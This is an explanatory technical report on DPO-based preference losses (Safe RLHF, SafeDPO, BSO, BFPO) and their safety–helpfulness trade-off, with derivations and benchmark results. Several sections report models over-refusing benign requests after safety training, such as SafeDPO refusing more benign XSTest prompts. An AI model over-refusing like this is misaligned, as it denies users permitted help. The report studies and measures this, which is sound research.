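# How preference-optimisation losses trade safety against helpfulness in language models

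## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the two goals

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which is labelled as better. Developers use this stage to teach a chat model to do what users ask, which researchers call helpfulness, and to avoid giving dangerous or abusive answers, which they call harmlessness or safety. The two goals agree on many prompts but conflict on some, such as a request for help laundering drug money, where doing what the user asks would be harmful. A model could avoid all harmful answers by refusing every request, but it would then be useless.

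The trade-off between safety and helpfulness depends partly on the data and partly on the loss, the formula that turns each comparison into a change in the model's weights. Many current losses are based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Public evidence about these losses comes mostly from models with downloadable weights, because makers of proprietary systems disclose little about their safety training, as Cherednichenko and Klypa point out in *Suan* (2026).

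### Imitation first, then comparison

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response, π(y | x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, where x is the prompt and y is the response. These products are tiny, so researchers work with their logarithms. A fifty-token response might have a log-probability of −60.

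A model fresh from pre-training can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts x with demonstration responses y and minimise −log π(y | x), which makes each demonstration more probable. Cherednichenko and Klypa, for instance, fine-tuned the pre-trained versions of eight model families on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and demonstrations, before starting preference training. SFT gives the model examples to copy but no comparisons between better and worse answers.

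A preference pair does. It holds a prompt x, a winner y_w and a loser y_l. To learn from such pairs, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

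A score gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this. The model also assumes that one number sums up how good a response is, which is reasonable for summaries of forum posts but much less so when annotators care about both usefulness and danger and differ in how they weigh the two.

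### Reward minus β times drift

Before DPO, the usual way to train on pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs r(x, y), by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs. Then the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to

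maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses sampled from the trained model π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities differ more. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

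Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The procedure takes a lot of computation, though, because the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs fresh samples throughout training. It also needs an additional critic network to estimate how much reward to expect, as Liu, Fang and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

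### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO removes the reward model and the sampling. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Find the best model for a given reward. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β. Now define

   π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

   where the normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. It makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Training cannot change Z(x), and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_opt. So π_opt is the optimum: the reference model, with the probability of each response scaled up or down according to its reward.

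2. Rewrite the reward as a log-ratio. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

   r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

   The last term is a nuisance, because Z(x) runs over every response the model could write and nobody can compute it exactly.

3. Cancel the constant. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) occurs in both rewards and drops out of the difference.

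4. Fit the labels. Put the model in training, π, in the place of π_opt, and choose the weights that make the observed labels most probable. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(u), with u = β · ( log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

The implicit margin u is β times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the winner relative to the loser, compared with the reference model. The DPO loss is then an ordinary classification loss on a fixed dataset.

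In theory, DPO and RLHF reach the same optimum, provided that the Bradley–Terry model describes the labels correctly, data is plentiful and training converges. Cherednichenko and Klypa doubt that real training runs come close enough to these conditions for the result to matter. They argue that training rarely converges and that some of the theoretical guarantees require pairs written by the reference model, whereas developers usually download pairs written by other models. Rafailov and colleagues had already recommended a partial remedy, fine-tuning the reference model on the winning responses before DPO begins. The objection is especially relevant to safety because the loss is computed only on responses in the dataset, while a model's behaviour on a new dangerous request depends on responses outside it.

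### One pair in numbers

Suppose the reference model gives the winner a log-probability of −60 and the loser −55, making the model about 148 times more likely to write the loser than the winner. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the loss behaves as follows.

| State of the model | log π of winner | log π of loser | u | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −60 | −55 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
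| A step in the wrong direction | −62 | −52 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.062 |
| Winner up, loser down | −58 | −63 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.027 |
| Both down, loser further | −66 | −71 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.027 |

Take the third row. The winner has gained 2 and the loser has lost 8, so the winner's relative gain is 10 and u = 0.1 × 10 = 1. The loss is −log σ(1) = 0.313. The gradient weight says how hard the pair still pulls on the model. It comes from differentiating the loss:

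gradient of L = −β · σ(−u) · (gradient of log π(y_w | x) − gradient of log π(y_l | x)).

At the start, σ(−u) is one half and the weight is 0.05. When u reaches 1, the weight falls to 0.027. A pair that the model ranks wrongly therefore gets more weight than one it has already learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, their model could degenerate.

The last two rows have the same margin, loss and weight, although in the fourth row the winner has become about 400 times less likely than at the start. A larger margin lowers the DPO loss however it comes about, and this has consequences for safety training.

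If β had been 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same shift of 10 would have given u = 5 and a gradient weight of about 0.003, so the pair would have had little further effect on the model. At 0.1, the pair continues to change the model. In theory, a lower β therefore allows more drift, but the relation is looser on safety data.

### Why one label is not enough

The first DPO experiments, in 2023, used models of up to six billion parameters, which is small by present standards. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's output to a human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Rafailov and colleagues also trained on 170,000 dialogues that Anthropic had collected to make assistants both helpful and harmless. Each dialogue carried a single label for the preferred response, and GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, so the experiment could not show how DPO affected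 safety.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other follows the instruction completely and is well organised. An annotator who judges only helpfulness should pick the second, and DPO will then raise the probability of the murder instructions relative to the refusal. This happens even though the label is correct for the question the annotator was asked and DPO has fitted it as intended.

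Kim, Kim and colleagues measured the effect in *SafeDPO* (2026). They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model, a design from 2023, with ordinary DPO, once on helpfulness labels and once on harmlessness labels from the same dataset. They tested both versions on the 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest, a question set designed to expose both too much and too little caution. The model answered 14.5% of these prompts harmlessly after training on helpfulness labels and 81.5% after training on harmlessness labels. Both runs used the same loss, so the gap came mainly from what the labels measured.

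One could instead ask annotators for an overall verdict that takes both goals into account. When Dai and colleagues tried this, annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness alone and 66.53% on safety alone. These moderate differences are consistent with people settling the conflict between the goals in different ways when nobody tells them how. A single Bradley–Terry score then has to fit a mixture of judgements.

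### The PKU-SafeRLHF data

Most of the research on this trade-off uses data from one group at Peking University. An early collection, *BeaverTails*, already separated helpfulness from harmlessness and covered 333,963 question–answer pairs. Its successor, which Ji, Hong and colleagues describe in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question–answer pairs with safety labels and 166,800 preference annotations. A pair with the full set of labels has three kinds of information:

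- a helpfulness preference, which names the more helpful response;
- a safety preference, which names the less harmful response;
- a flag for each response, here s = 1 for unsafe and s = 0 for safe.

Papers code the flag differently. Dai and colleagues use +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and the "winner" in their safety data is the more harmful response. Kim and colleagues use h for what this report calls s.

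A response gets s = 0 only if it poses no risk in any of 19 categories, which range from insults to endangering national security. The flag applies to the question and response together, so a safe reply to a dangerous question counts as safe. Annotators judge helpfulness by accuracy, the amount of relevant information and how well the response follows the instruction. The guidelines warn that safety often conflicts with these criteria and treat it as independent of them, so accurate and complete instructions for a bomb would be judged highly helpful.

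However, the helpfulness preference sometimes favours the safer answer. The same guidelines rate a refusal that explains the danger above a bare "Sorry, I can't help you". In one published example, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response describes how to do it through an intermediary. The other warns against it and recommends a lawyer, and it wins on both helpfulness and safety. In another example, about breaking into a government database, both responses have s = 1, and the more helpful one is also the more harmful. The conflict therefore occurs mainly in mixed pairs (one safe and one unsafe response) where the unsafe response won on helpfulness.

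Some features of the data limit what any experiment on it can show. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts after being instructed to produce requests that break a safety guideline, so the data is much less informative about ordinary requests. The responses come from Alpaca models built on the first three generations of Meta's Llama, all from before 2025. The labels are also noisy. Although annotators had suggestions from GPT-4, crowdworkers and researchers agreed on only 83.8% of the cases used to check consistency. Many later papers use PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a smaller release with about 27,000 training and 3,000 test entries.

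Ji and colleagues compared separate labels with an overall verdict by training on each. For the Alpaca model built on Llama 2, switching from an overall verdict to separate labels raised the win rate over the untrained model from 84.3% to 87.4% on helpfulness and from 88.6% to 94.0% on harmlessness. For the oldest of the three models, the harmlessness win rate rose only from 86.1% to 86.5%. The runs with separate labels also used a different algorithm, Safe RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

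### Safe RLHF, the starting point

Most of the losses that add safety to DPO derive from Safe RLHF, a method by Dai and colleagues. Safe RLHF keeps the reinforcement learning of RLHF and uses separate models for helpfulness and safety.

The reward model R learns from the helpfulness preferences in the usual way. A second network, the cost model C, learns from the safety preferences and the flags together. If y_a is the more harmful response of a pair and y_b the less harmful, its loss is

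−log σ(C(x, y_a) − C(x, y_b)) − [ s · log σ(C(x, y)) + (1 − s) · log σ(−C(x, y)), added up over both responses ].

The first term ranks the responses by harm. The second pushes the cost of an unsafe response above zero and the cost of a safe one below zero, so that zero separates safe from unsafe. An ordinary reward model has no such threshold, because the Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between rewards.

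With a zero point, a developer can state safety as a limit. Ideally, the trained model would maximise the average reward while every response it could write had a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot guarantee that for every response, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead. They require average cost + d ≤ 0, where a larger d makes the limit stricter. This requirement is weaker because low-cost responses can offset high-cost ones. With d = 0, for example, five responses with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of +5.

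To train under the limit they use a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on the cost that changes during training:

minimise over the model, and maximise over λ ≥ 0: −(average reward) + λ · (average cost + d).

The two updates alternate. λ rises while the model exceeds the limit, which increases the penalty on harm. It falls once the model is within the limit, so training can focus on helpfulness again.

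Dai and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. From the second round on, they added red-teaming prompts, which are designed to provoke harmful answers. Annotators flagged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In pairwise comparisons, human judges also found the final model considerably more helpful. Because the starting model was weak on both counts, it had room to improve on both, and we can't tell from this result whether a strong model would have to lose helpfulness to become safer. The cost model classified 95.62% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the later two.

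Later papers extend this constrained formulation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF but criticises it for offering no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) drops the fitted reward model and proves that its algorithms converge. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026) goes further and requires every version of the model that runs during training to respect the limits. Many developers face a more practical obstacle, because Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and constant sampling, which DPO had made unnecessary for a single goal.

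### Terms for the outcome

Researchers compare these methods using a handful of measures. Some of these measures use a "judge", a language model that scores responses or chooses between them.

- Harmless ratio: the share of responses that a classifier, a judge or an annotator marks as safe.
- Attack success rate: the share of malicious prompts that draw an unsafe response.
- Over-refusal: refusing, fully or partly, a request that is in fact benign, such as how to kill a character in a video game.
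- Win rate: the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to that of a fixed opponent.
- Length-controlled win rate: a win rate with a statistical adjustment that estimates the result for responses of equal length.

A plot of safety against helpfulness shows each trained model as a point. The Pareto frontier is the set of points at which neither measure can improve without a loss on the other. Dai and colleagues plotted models trained with a fixed weight on the cost in place of the moving multiplier λ, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one measure but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the model trained with the moving multiplier did better still.

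## Building safety labels into the pairs: swapping, discarding and margins

Safe RLHF enforces its safety limit with a cost model and reinforcement learning. Some simpler methods keep DPO's single training run and build the safety flags into the preference pairs. Depending on the flags, these methods change which response counts as the winner, remove the pair, or require a larger gap between the two responses. The simplest is SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues released in May 2025 and published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

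### From a hard limit to edited pairs

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be safe but settled for limiting the average cost. Kim and colleagues return to requiring that every response be safe. They follow the derivation of DPO but use a different reward.

1. Give every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity and leave the rewards of safe responses alone. The optimal model is still π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), but exp(−∞) is zero, so this model never writes an unsafe response. Among safe responses it favours the more helpful ones, as before.

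2. Work out which response should win each pair under the new reward. The gap between a safe and an unsafe response is now infinite, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the safe one a 100% chance of winning. The helpfulness label matters only when both responses are safe.

3. Edit the data to match. A pair with a safe winner stays as it is. If the winner is unsafe and the loser safe, the two swap places. If both are unsafe, the pair leaves the dataset, since the ideal model would write neither response.

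4. Train on the edited pairs with the DPO loss and a safety margin Δ ≥ 0:

   L = −log σ(u − (s_l − s_w) · Δ).

After the editing, s_l − s_w equals 1 for a mixed pair and 0 for a pair of safe responses. The loss is therefore −log σ(u − Δ) on mixed pairs and the ordinary DPO loss on all others. In the would-be serial killer example, SafeDPO makes the refusal the winner and requires it to lead by an extra Δ.

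The derivation assumes that on every prompt the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability δ. Kim and colleagues consider this mild because a model can always refuse. They also prove that a finite penalty C on unsafe responses comes arbitrarily close to the infinite one. To keep the total probability of unsafe responses below ε, it is enough that

C ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β log((1 − δ)/δ) + β log((1 − ε)/ε),

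where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. If rewards span 10 points, β is 0.1, δ is 1% and ε is 0.1%, a penalty of about 11.2 will do. Nearly all of it goes on outweighing the largest possible helpfulness advantage.

SafeDPO also needs less memory and training time than Safe RLHF. It keeps two networks in memory during training, the model and its reference, whereas Safe RLHF keeps six. In tests by Kim and colleagues, SafeDPO took 1,388 seconds and Safe RLHF about 35,200, including the time to fit its reward and cost models. SafeDPO also needs annotators only to flag unsafe responses, not to rank them by harm. However, it treats all unsafe responses as equally bad. An insult and a bomb recipe both get a reward of minus infinity, and the model can't learn from the discarded pairs that one unsafe answer is worse than another.

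### One mixed pair in numbers

Suppose a user asks for help laundering drug money. The reference model assigns a log-probability of −60 to a refusal and −55 to detailed instructions, and the annotator found the instructions more helpful. SafeDPO swaps the pair, so the refusal becomes the preferred response, y_w.

Suppose that after some training the refusal has a log-probability of −50 and the instructions have one of −95. The refusal has gained 10 and the instructions have lost 40, a relative shift of 50, which with β = 0.1 gives u = 5. The refusal is now e⁴⁵ times as likely as the instructions. Under the ordinary DPO loss this pair would have almost no further effect on training, but with the margin Δ it still has nearly its full effect. The table omits the constant factor β from the gradient weight, β · σ(Δ − u).

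| u | Relative shift in log-probability | Weight, Δ = 0 | Weight, Δ = 10 | Weight, Δ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 100 | under 0.001 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 150 | under 0.001 | 0.007 | 1.000 |

The margin changes how strong the update is and how long it lasts, but not its direction. The weight falls to one half when the relative shift reaches 100 with Δ = 10, or 500 with Δ = 50. If the whole shift of 500 came from making an unsafe answer of 100 tokens less likely, each token's probability would have to fall by a factor of about 150 on average.

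### Results on Alpaca-7B

For their main comparison, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and used the result as the reference model. They then trained SafeDPO and three versions of DPO from this model for three epochs, with β = 0.1 throughout and Δ = 10 for SafeDPO. One version of DPO used the helpfulness labels and another used the harmlessness labels. The third used the helpfulness labels but left out every pair with an unsafe winner, to test whether filtering alone is enough.

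Kim and colleagues scored the answers to 798 test prompts with two published models from the Peking University group. The reward model measured helpfulness, and they rescaled its scores so that the reference model gets 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels gets 10. They used the cost model to calculate the harmless ratio, the share of answers with a cost of at most zero.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio |
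|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.00 | 45.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 10.00 | 37.6% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 0.52 | 75.7% |
| DPO without unsafe winners | 9.08 | 49.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 89.0% |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.9% |

Filtering kept most of the helpfulness but left half the answers unsafe. The filtered dataset differs from SafeDPO's only in the pairs with an unsafe winner and a safe loser, which filtering removes and SafeDPO reverses. In the mixed pairs that remain, the safe answer was also the more helpful one, so there are no examples in which a refusal beats a more useful but harmful answer. The model seems to need such examples. Even at Δ = 0, where the reversed pairs are the only difference, SafeDPO was about as safe and as helpful as Safe RLHF. Reversing the pairs therefore accounts for most of the gain in safety and most of the loss of helpfulness.

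SafeDPO kept less than half of the improvement that DPO made on helpfulness labels. Part of this loss comes from the model declining harmful requests, which make up most of the prompts in this dataset. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how SafeDPO affects ordinary requests, but it did refuse more benign XSTest prompts than any other method compared.

SafeDPO's eight-point lead over Safe RLHF in the harmless ratio is far too big to be sampling error on 798 prompts. Its lead in helpfulness is less certain, because the gap is only about two standard errors. Over three random seeds, SafeDPO averaged 4.38 (standard error 0.11) and Safe RLHF averaged 3.25 (standard error 0.54). With unchanged settings, SafeDPO reached harmless ratios between 95.5% and 97.9% on five models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, all from before 2025.

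Cherednichenko and Klypa later ran SafeDPO with its default settings on their eight model families. It was again among the safest methods on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, but so was ordinary DPO. Both refused more benign requests and wrote worse answers than the less safe methods. SafeDPO's safety gain therefore carried over to other models, but its large lead over DPO did not. The size of that lead depends heavily on the version of DPO used for comparison, since DPO's harmless ratio in the Alpaca experiment ranged from 37.6% to 75.7% depending on the labels.

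### What the margin adds

Kim and colleagues varied Δ over 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The harmless ratio was high at every setting, and they recommend values up to 10. Helpfulness deteriorated at Δ = 50.

They also added the margin to the three versions of DPO without swapping any pairs. The scores at Δ = 0 differ slightly from those in the main comparison.

| Training | Helpfulness, Δ = 0 → 10 | Harmless ratio, Δ = 0 → 10 |
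|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 10.00 → 9.18 | 38.6% → 51.6% |
| DPO without unsafe winners | 9.04 → 8.82 | 50.5% → 62.1% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 1.04 → 3.43 | 76.8% → 93.9% |

The formula explains the poor result on helpfulness labels. When the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, s_l − s_w is −1 and the loss becomes −log σ(u + Δ). At the start of training, with Δ = 10, such a pair has a weight of about 0.00005. The margin almost eliminates the pair's influence but cannot reverse its preference, so it acts much like filtering. The harmless ratio of 51.6% is close to the 50.5% that filtering achieved without a margin.

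Kim and colleagues conclude that SafeDPO depends mainly on the swap and that the margin alone is not enough. However, the margin can contribute a lot once the safe response is the winner. With harmlessness labels, which already rank the less harmful response first, mixed pairs mostly need no swapping, and the margin raised the harmless ratio by 17 points while also improving helpfulness. SafeDPO had less room for improvement because its harmless ratio was already high at Δ = 0.

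A single Δ also treats all kinds of harm alike. In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue that this produces models that look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a minority of harm categories. Their version of DPO has a separate margin for each category and adapts it during training.

### An optimum that training never reaches

Kim and colleagues prove that Δ leaves the set of optimal models unchanged, and their conference slides present it as a way to separate safe from unsafe responses without changing the optimum. They consider each type of pair in turn. When both responses are safe, the loss does not contain Δ. Pairs with two unsafe responses are no longer in the data. When only one response is safe, the optimal model already gives the unsafe one zero probability, so requiring a wider gap makes no difference.

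This is correct only in the limit. A probability of zero means a log-probability of minus infinity and hence an infinite u. On a mixed pair, −log σ(u − Δ) keeps falling as u grows, so no finite u minimises it. A language model computes its probabilities with softmax, which never returns exactly zero, so every trained model stops short of the optimum. How far it gets depends on Δ.

The size of the effect can be roughly estimated from a simplified case in which one mixed pair is trained in isolation and u rises from zero at a speed equal to the weight σ(Δ − u). After 100 units of time, u reaches 4.6 with Δ = 0, 14.4 with Δ = 10 and 53.8 with Δ = 50. Training ten times as long with Δ = 0 raises u only to 6.9. The three runs have the same optimum, but no realistic amount of training would bring their values of u together.

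In a real model, pairs also compete for the same parameters. A large Δ keeps the gradient weight of mixed pairs near 1, while the gradient weight of safe pairs starts at one half and falls as the model learns them, so safety takes up a growing share of each update. In practice, Δ therefore helps set the balance between safety and helpfulness, even though it is neutral in the theorem.

The decline at Δ = 50 fits this account. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the constant weight, which makes the update push the unsafe response down at full strength however unlikely it has already become. Rafailov and colleagues had seen models degenerate when they removed the weighting from DPO. β also does not bound u from above for mixed pairs.

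### BSO and the search for a principled margin

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, object that SafeDPO adds its margin as a heuristic and does not derive it from the training objective. Their method, Bregman Safety Optimization, starts from a finite penalty. An unsafe response loses C points of reward:

r_safe(x, y) = r(x, y) − C · s.

Repeating the derivation of DPO with this reward gives the odds of the winner against the loser under the optimal model. They are the product of three factors:

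- the same odds under the reference model;
- the odds that annotators find the winner more helpful, raised to the power 1/β;
- a safety correction, exp(−C(s_w − s_l)/β).

Nguyen and colleagues rearrange this into two ratios that should be equal. The data ratio, R_data, is the probability that annotators prefer the loser divided by the probability that they prefer the winner. The model ratio is

R = exp(−(u + C(s_w − s_l))).

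The model is optimal if R equals R_data for every pair, so training becomes density-ratio matching. This means fitting a model to the ratio of two probabilities without estimating either separately.

To measure the mismatch, they use a Bregman divergence. One chooses a convex function h, draws its tangent at R and measures how far h lies above that tangent at R_data. The distance is zero only if the two ratios are equal. R_data is unknown, but Nguyen and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, the average divergence equals the average of

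h′(R) · R − h(R) − h′(1/R),

which contains only the model ratio. Each choice of h gives a different loss with the same optimum.

With a logistic h, the loss is −log σ(u + C(s_w − s_l)), which has the same form as SafeDPO's formula, with C in place of Δ. The methods differ in their labels, because Nguyen and colleagues' derivation uses the original helpfulness labels and SafeDPO uses swapped ones. Their claim to have recovered SafeDPO as a special case is therefore true of the formula but not of the method.

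With the original labels, the loss has a finite optimum. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer an unsafe answer to a safe one, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If safety is worth C = 10 points of helpfulness, the unsafe answer ends up 9 points behind. The loss, averaged over annotators, is lowest when the safe answer's lead u is exactly 9, and a larger lead increases it. If the data has only one label for each pair, this optimum still exists in theory, but only as an average over similar pairs.

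After swapping, the safe answer wins 100% of the time, R_data is zero, and the loss keeps falling as u grows, whatever the value of C. The two methods agree only as C goes to infinity. With a finite C and the original labels, the supposed special case is the loss that Kim and colleagues tested when they added the margin to DPO on helpfulness labels. In that test, nearly half the answers were still unsafe.

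Nguyen and colleagues do swap and discard pairs when they train BSO. They found training with a large C unstable, because the factor exp(−C(s_w − s_l)) becomes very large or close to zero. They argue that a large enough C would reverse every pair with an unsafe winner, so they reverse those pairs in the data and use a more moderate C in the loss. The swap then replaces the large penalty, and the moderate C adds a second one. This C is a margin as heuristic as Δ, and no longer the penalty from the derivation.

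### The weight function of BSO

BSO does differ from SafeDPO in how it weights pairs. For any h, the gradient has the same direction as in DPO, multiplied by a weight that depends on R. With the logistic h, the weight is R/(1 + R), which is one half at R = 1 and approaches 1 as R grows. A mixed pair can therefore count at most twice as much as an untrained pair of safe responses. Nguyen and colleagues consider this too little. They prefer a function called scaled Basu's power divergence, whose weight is

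W(R) = (R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ)) / 4.

It also equals one half at R = 1, so safe pairs start with the same weight as in DPO. But it grows without limit on mixed pairs, and it grows faster when λ is higher.

This is the opposite of the diagnosis by Kim and colleagues, who blame the degradation at Δ = 50 on a weight that stays near 1 for too long. With the settings of the main BSO runs, C = 30 and λ = 0.2, a mixed pair starts with R = e³⁰ and a weight of about 10¹⁵, compared with one half for a pair of safe responses. Training still works because Nguyen and colleagues clip the gradient, shrinking any update whose overall length exceeds 10. But clipping shrinks all parts of the update equally, so the safe pairs in the same batch contribute almost nothing. Until u comes close to C, the model therefore learns practically nothing but safety from any batch with a mixed pair. This would explain why too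 large a C harms the model.

The experiments used two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), with the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset and the same two scoring models as the SafeDPO study. On both models, BSO achieved a better combination of helpfulness and safety than SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and SACPO (which trains for helpfulness first and safety second), though its lead was smaller on Llama. DeepSeek-V4, a language model used as a judge, also ranked BSO first on Llama for both helpfulness and safety.

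Nguyen and colleagues then varied the two parameters on the Qwen model:

- They tried eight values of C from 5 to 50, with λ = 0.2. Low values kept helpfulness high but hardly improved safety. C = 30 gave the best balance, with a harmless ratio slightly above SafeDPO's. From C = 40 the results got worse, and the extra caution no longer made the model safer.
- They tried six values of λ from 0 to 1, with C = 30. The best was 0.2. Results declined gradually at 0.3 and 0.5, and both measures collapsed at 0.6 and 1.0.

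The poor safety at low C is hard to reconcile with the SafeDPO results, where swapping was enough at Δ = 0. The two studies used different models and weight functions, so it is unclear which difference is responsible. The useful range of λ is also narrow. Nguyen and colleagues chose C and λ using the same kind of scores they report in the main comparison, and they describe no similar search for SafeDPO, so part of BSO's lead may come from tuning. In both studies a large margin did damage, at 50 for SafeDPO and from 40 upwards for BSO.

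### BFPO: a finite target for every pair

Kim and colleagues suggest that a different loss might reduce SafeDPO's excessive caution, and name identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a candidate. IPO is a relative of DPO from 2023 with a squared loss. It sets a fixed target for the winner's relative gain in log-probability and penalises the model for missing it in either direction, so the gap cannot grow forever. Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO) had already combined a squared loss with safety flags. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, begin by ranking responses from best to worst:

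1. safe and helpful;
2. safe but less helpful;
3. unsafe and unhelpful;
4. unsafe and helpful.

Helpfulness is a merit in a safe response and a fault in an unsafe one, since a detailed harmful answer does more damage than a vague one. To turn the ranking into a number for each pair, let y_w be the more helpful response, whatever its safety. In the notation used so far, the label is

g = 1 − α − 1.5 · s_w + 0.5 · s_l,

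where α is an adjustable shift, normally 0.5. The loss is

L = (u/β − g/τ)².

The term u/β is the more helpful response's gain in log-probability relative to the less helpful one. The coefficient τ plays the role of β in DPO. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.01, so the targets are 100 times the labels. A negative target means the less helpful response should gain instead, which has the same effect as swapping the pair.

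| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Filtering | SafeDPO | BFPO target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keep | Keep | +50 |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep | Keep, with margin | +100 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Remove | Swap, with margin | −100 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Remove | Remove | −50 |

BFPO's targets for mixed pairs are similar in size to SafeDPO's margin. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, the weight in SafeDPO falls to one half at a relative shift of 100, which is also BFPO's target. Beyond that point, SafeDPO still increases the shift, but more weakly, whereas BFPO reduces it. BFPO also trains on pairs in which both responses are unsafe, favouring the less helpful one.

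Zhang and colleagues prove that their loss, BFPO, has the same solution as reinforcement learning with a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. The proof assumes that the model being trained writes both responses in each pair. Their experiments use public datasets of responses written by other models, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. In a toy problem with four possible answers, BFPO recovered the intended ranking, while DPO and IPO could only rank the answers by helpfulness because they had no access to the safety flags.

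In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They treated all responses in the helpfulness data as safe. For DPO and IPO on the mixture, the winner was the more helpful response in the helpfulness data and the safer response in the safety data. BFPO also drew equal numbers of pairs from the two datasets at each step. Helpfulness in the table is a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The harmless ratio comes from a classifier that checked answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful text.

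| Training | Win rate | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 11.0% | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| DPO, both | 14.7% | 39.7% |
| IPO, both | 13.2% | 89.8% |
| BFPO, both | 13.3% | 95.2% |
| BFPO, both, with α = 0 and no balancing | 15.6% | 88.8% |

BFPO came within two points of the safest model and had three times its win rate. Compared with DPO on the same mixture, it raised the harmless ratio by 55 points, more than doubling it, and lost 1.4 points in win rate. But IPO, which has a squared loss and no ranking function, achieved 50 of those 55 points. Without the shift α and the balanced sampling, BFPO was slightly less safe than IPO, though more helpful. Most of the improvement over DPO seems to come from the squared loss, with the ranking function adding a smaller gain that depends on its setup. However, Cherednichenko and Klypa found that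 IPO made their eight model families only marginally safer, so the benefit of a squared loss is not assured.

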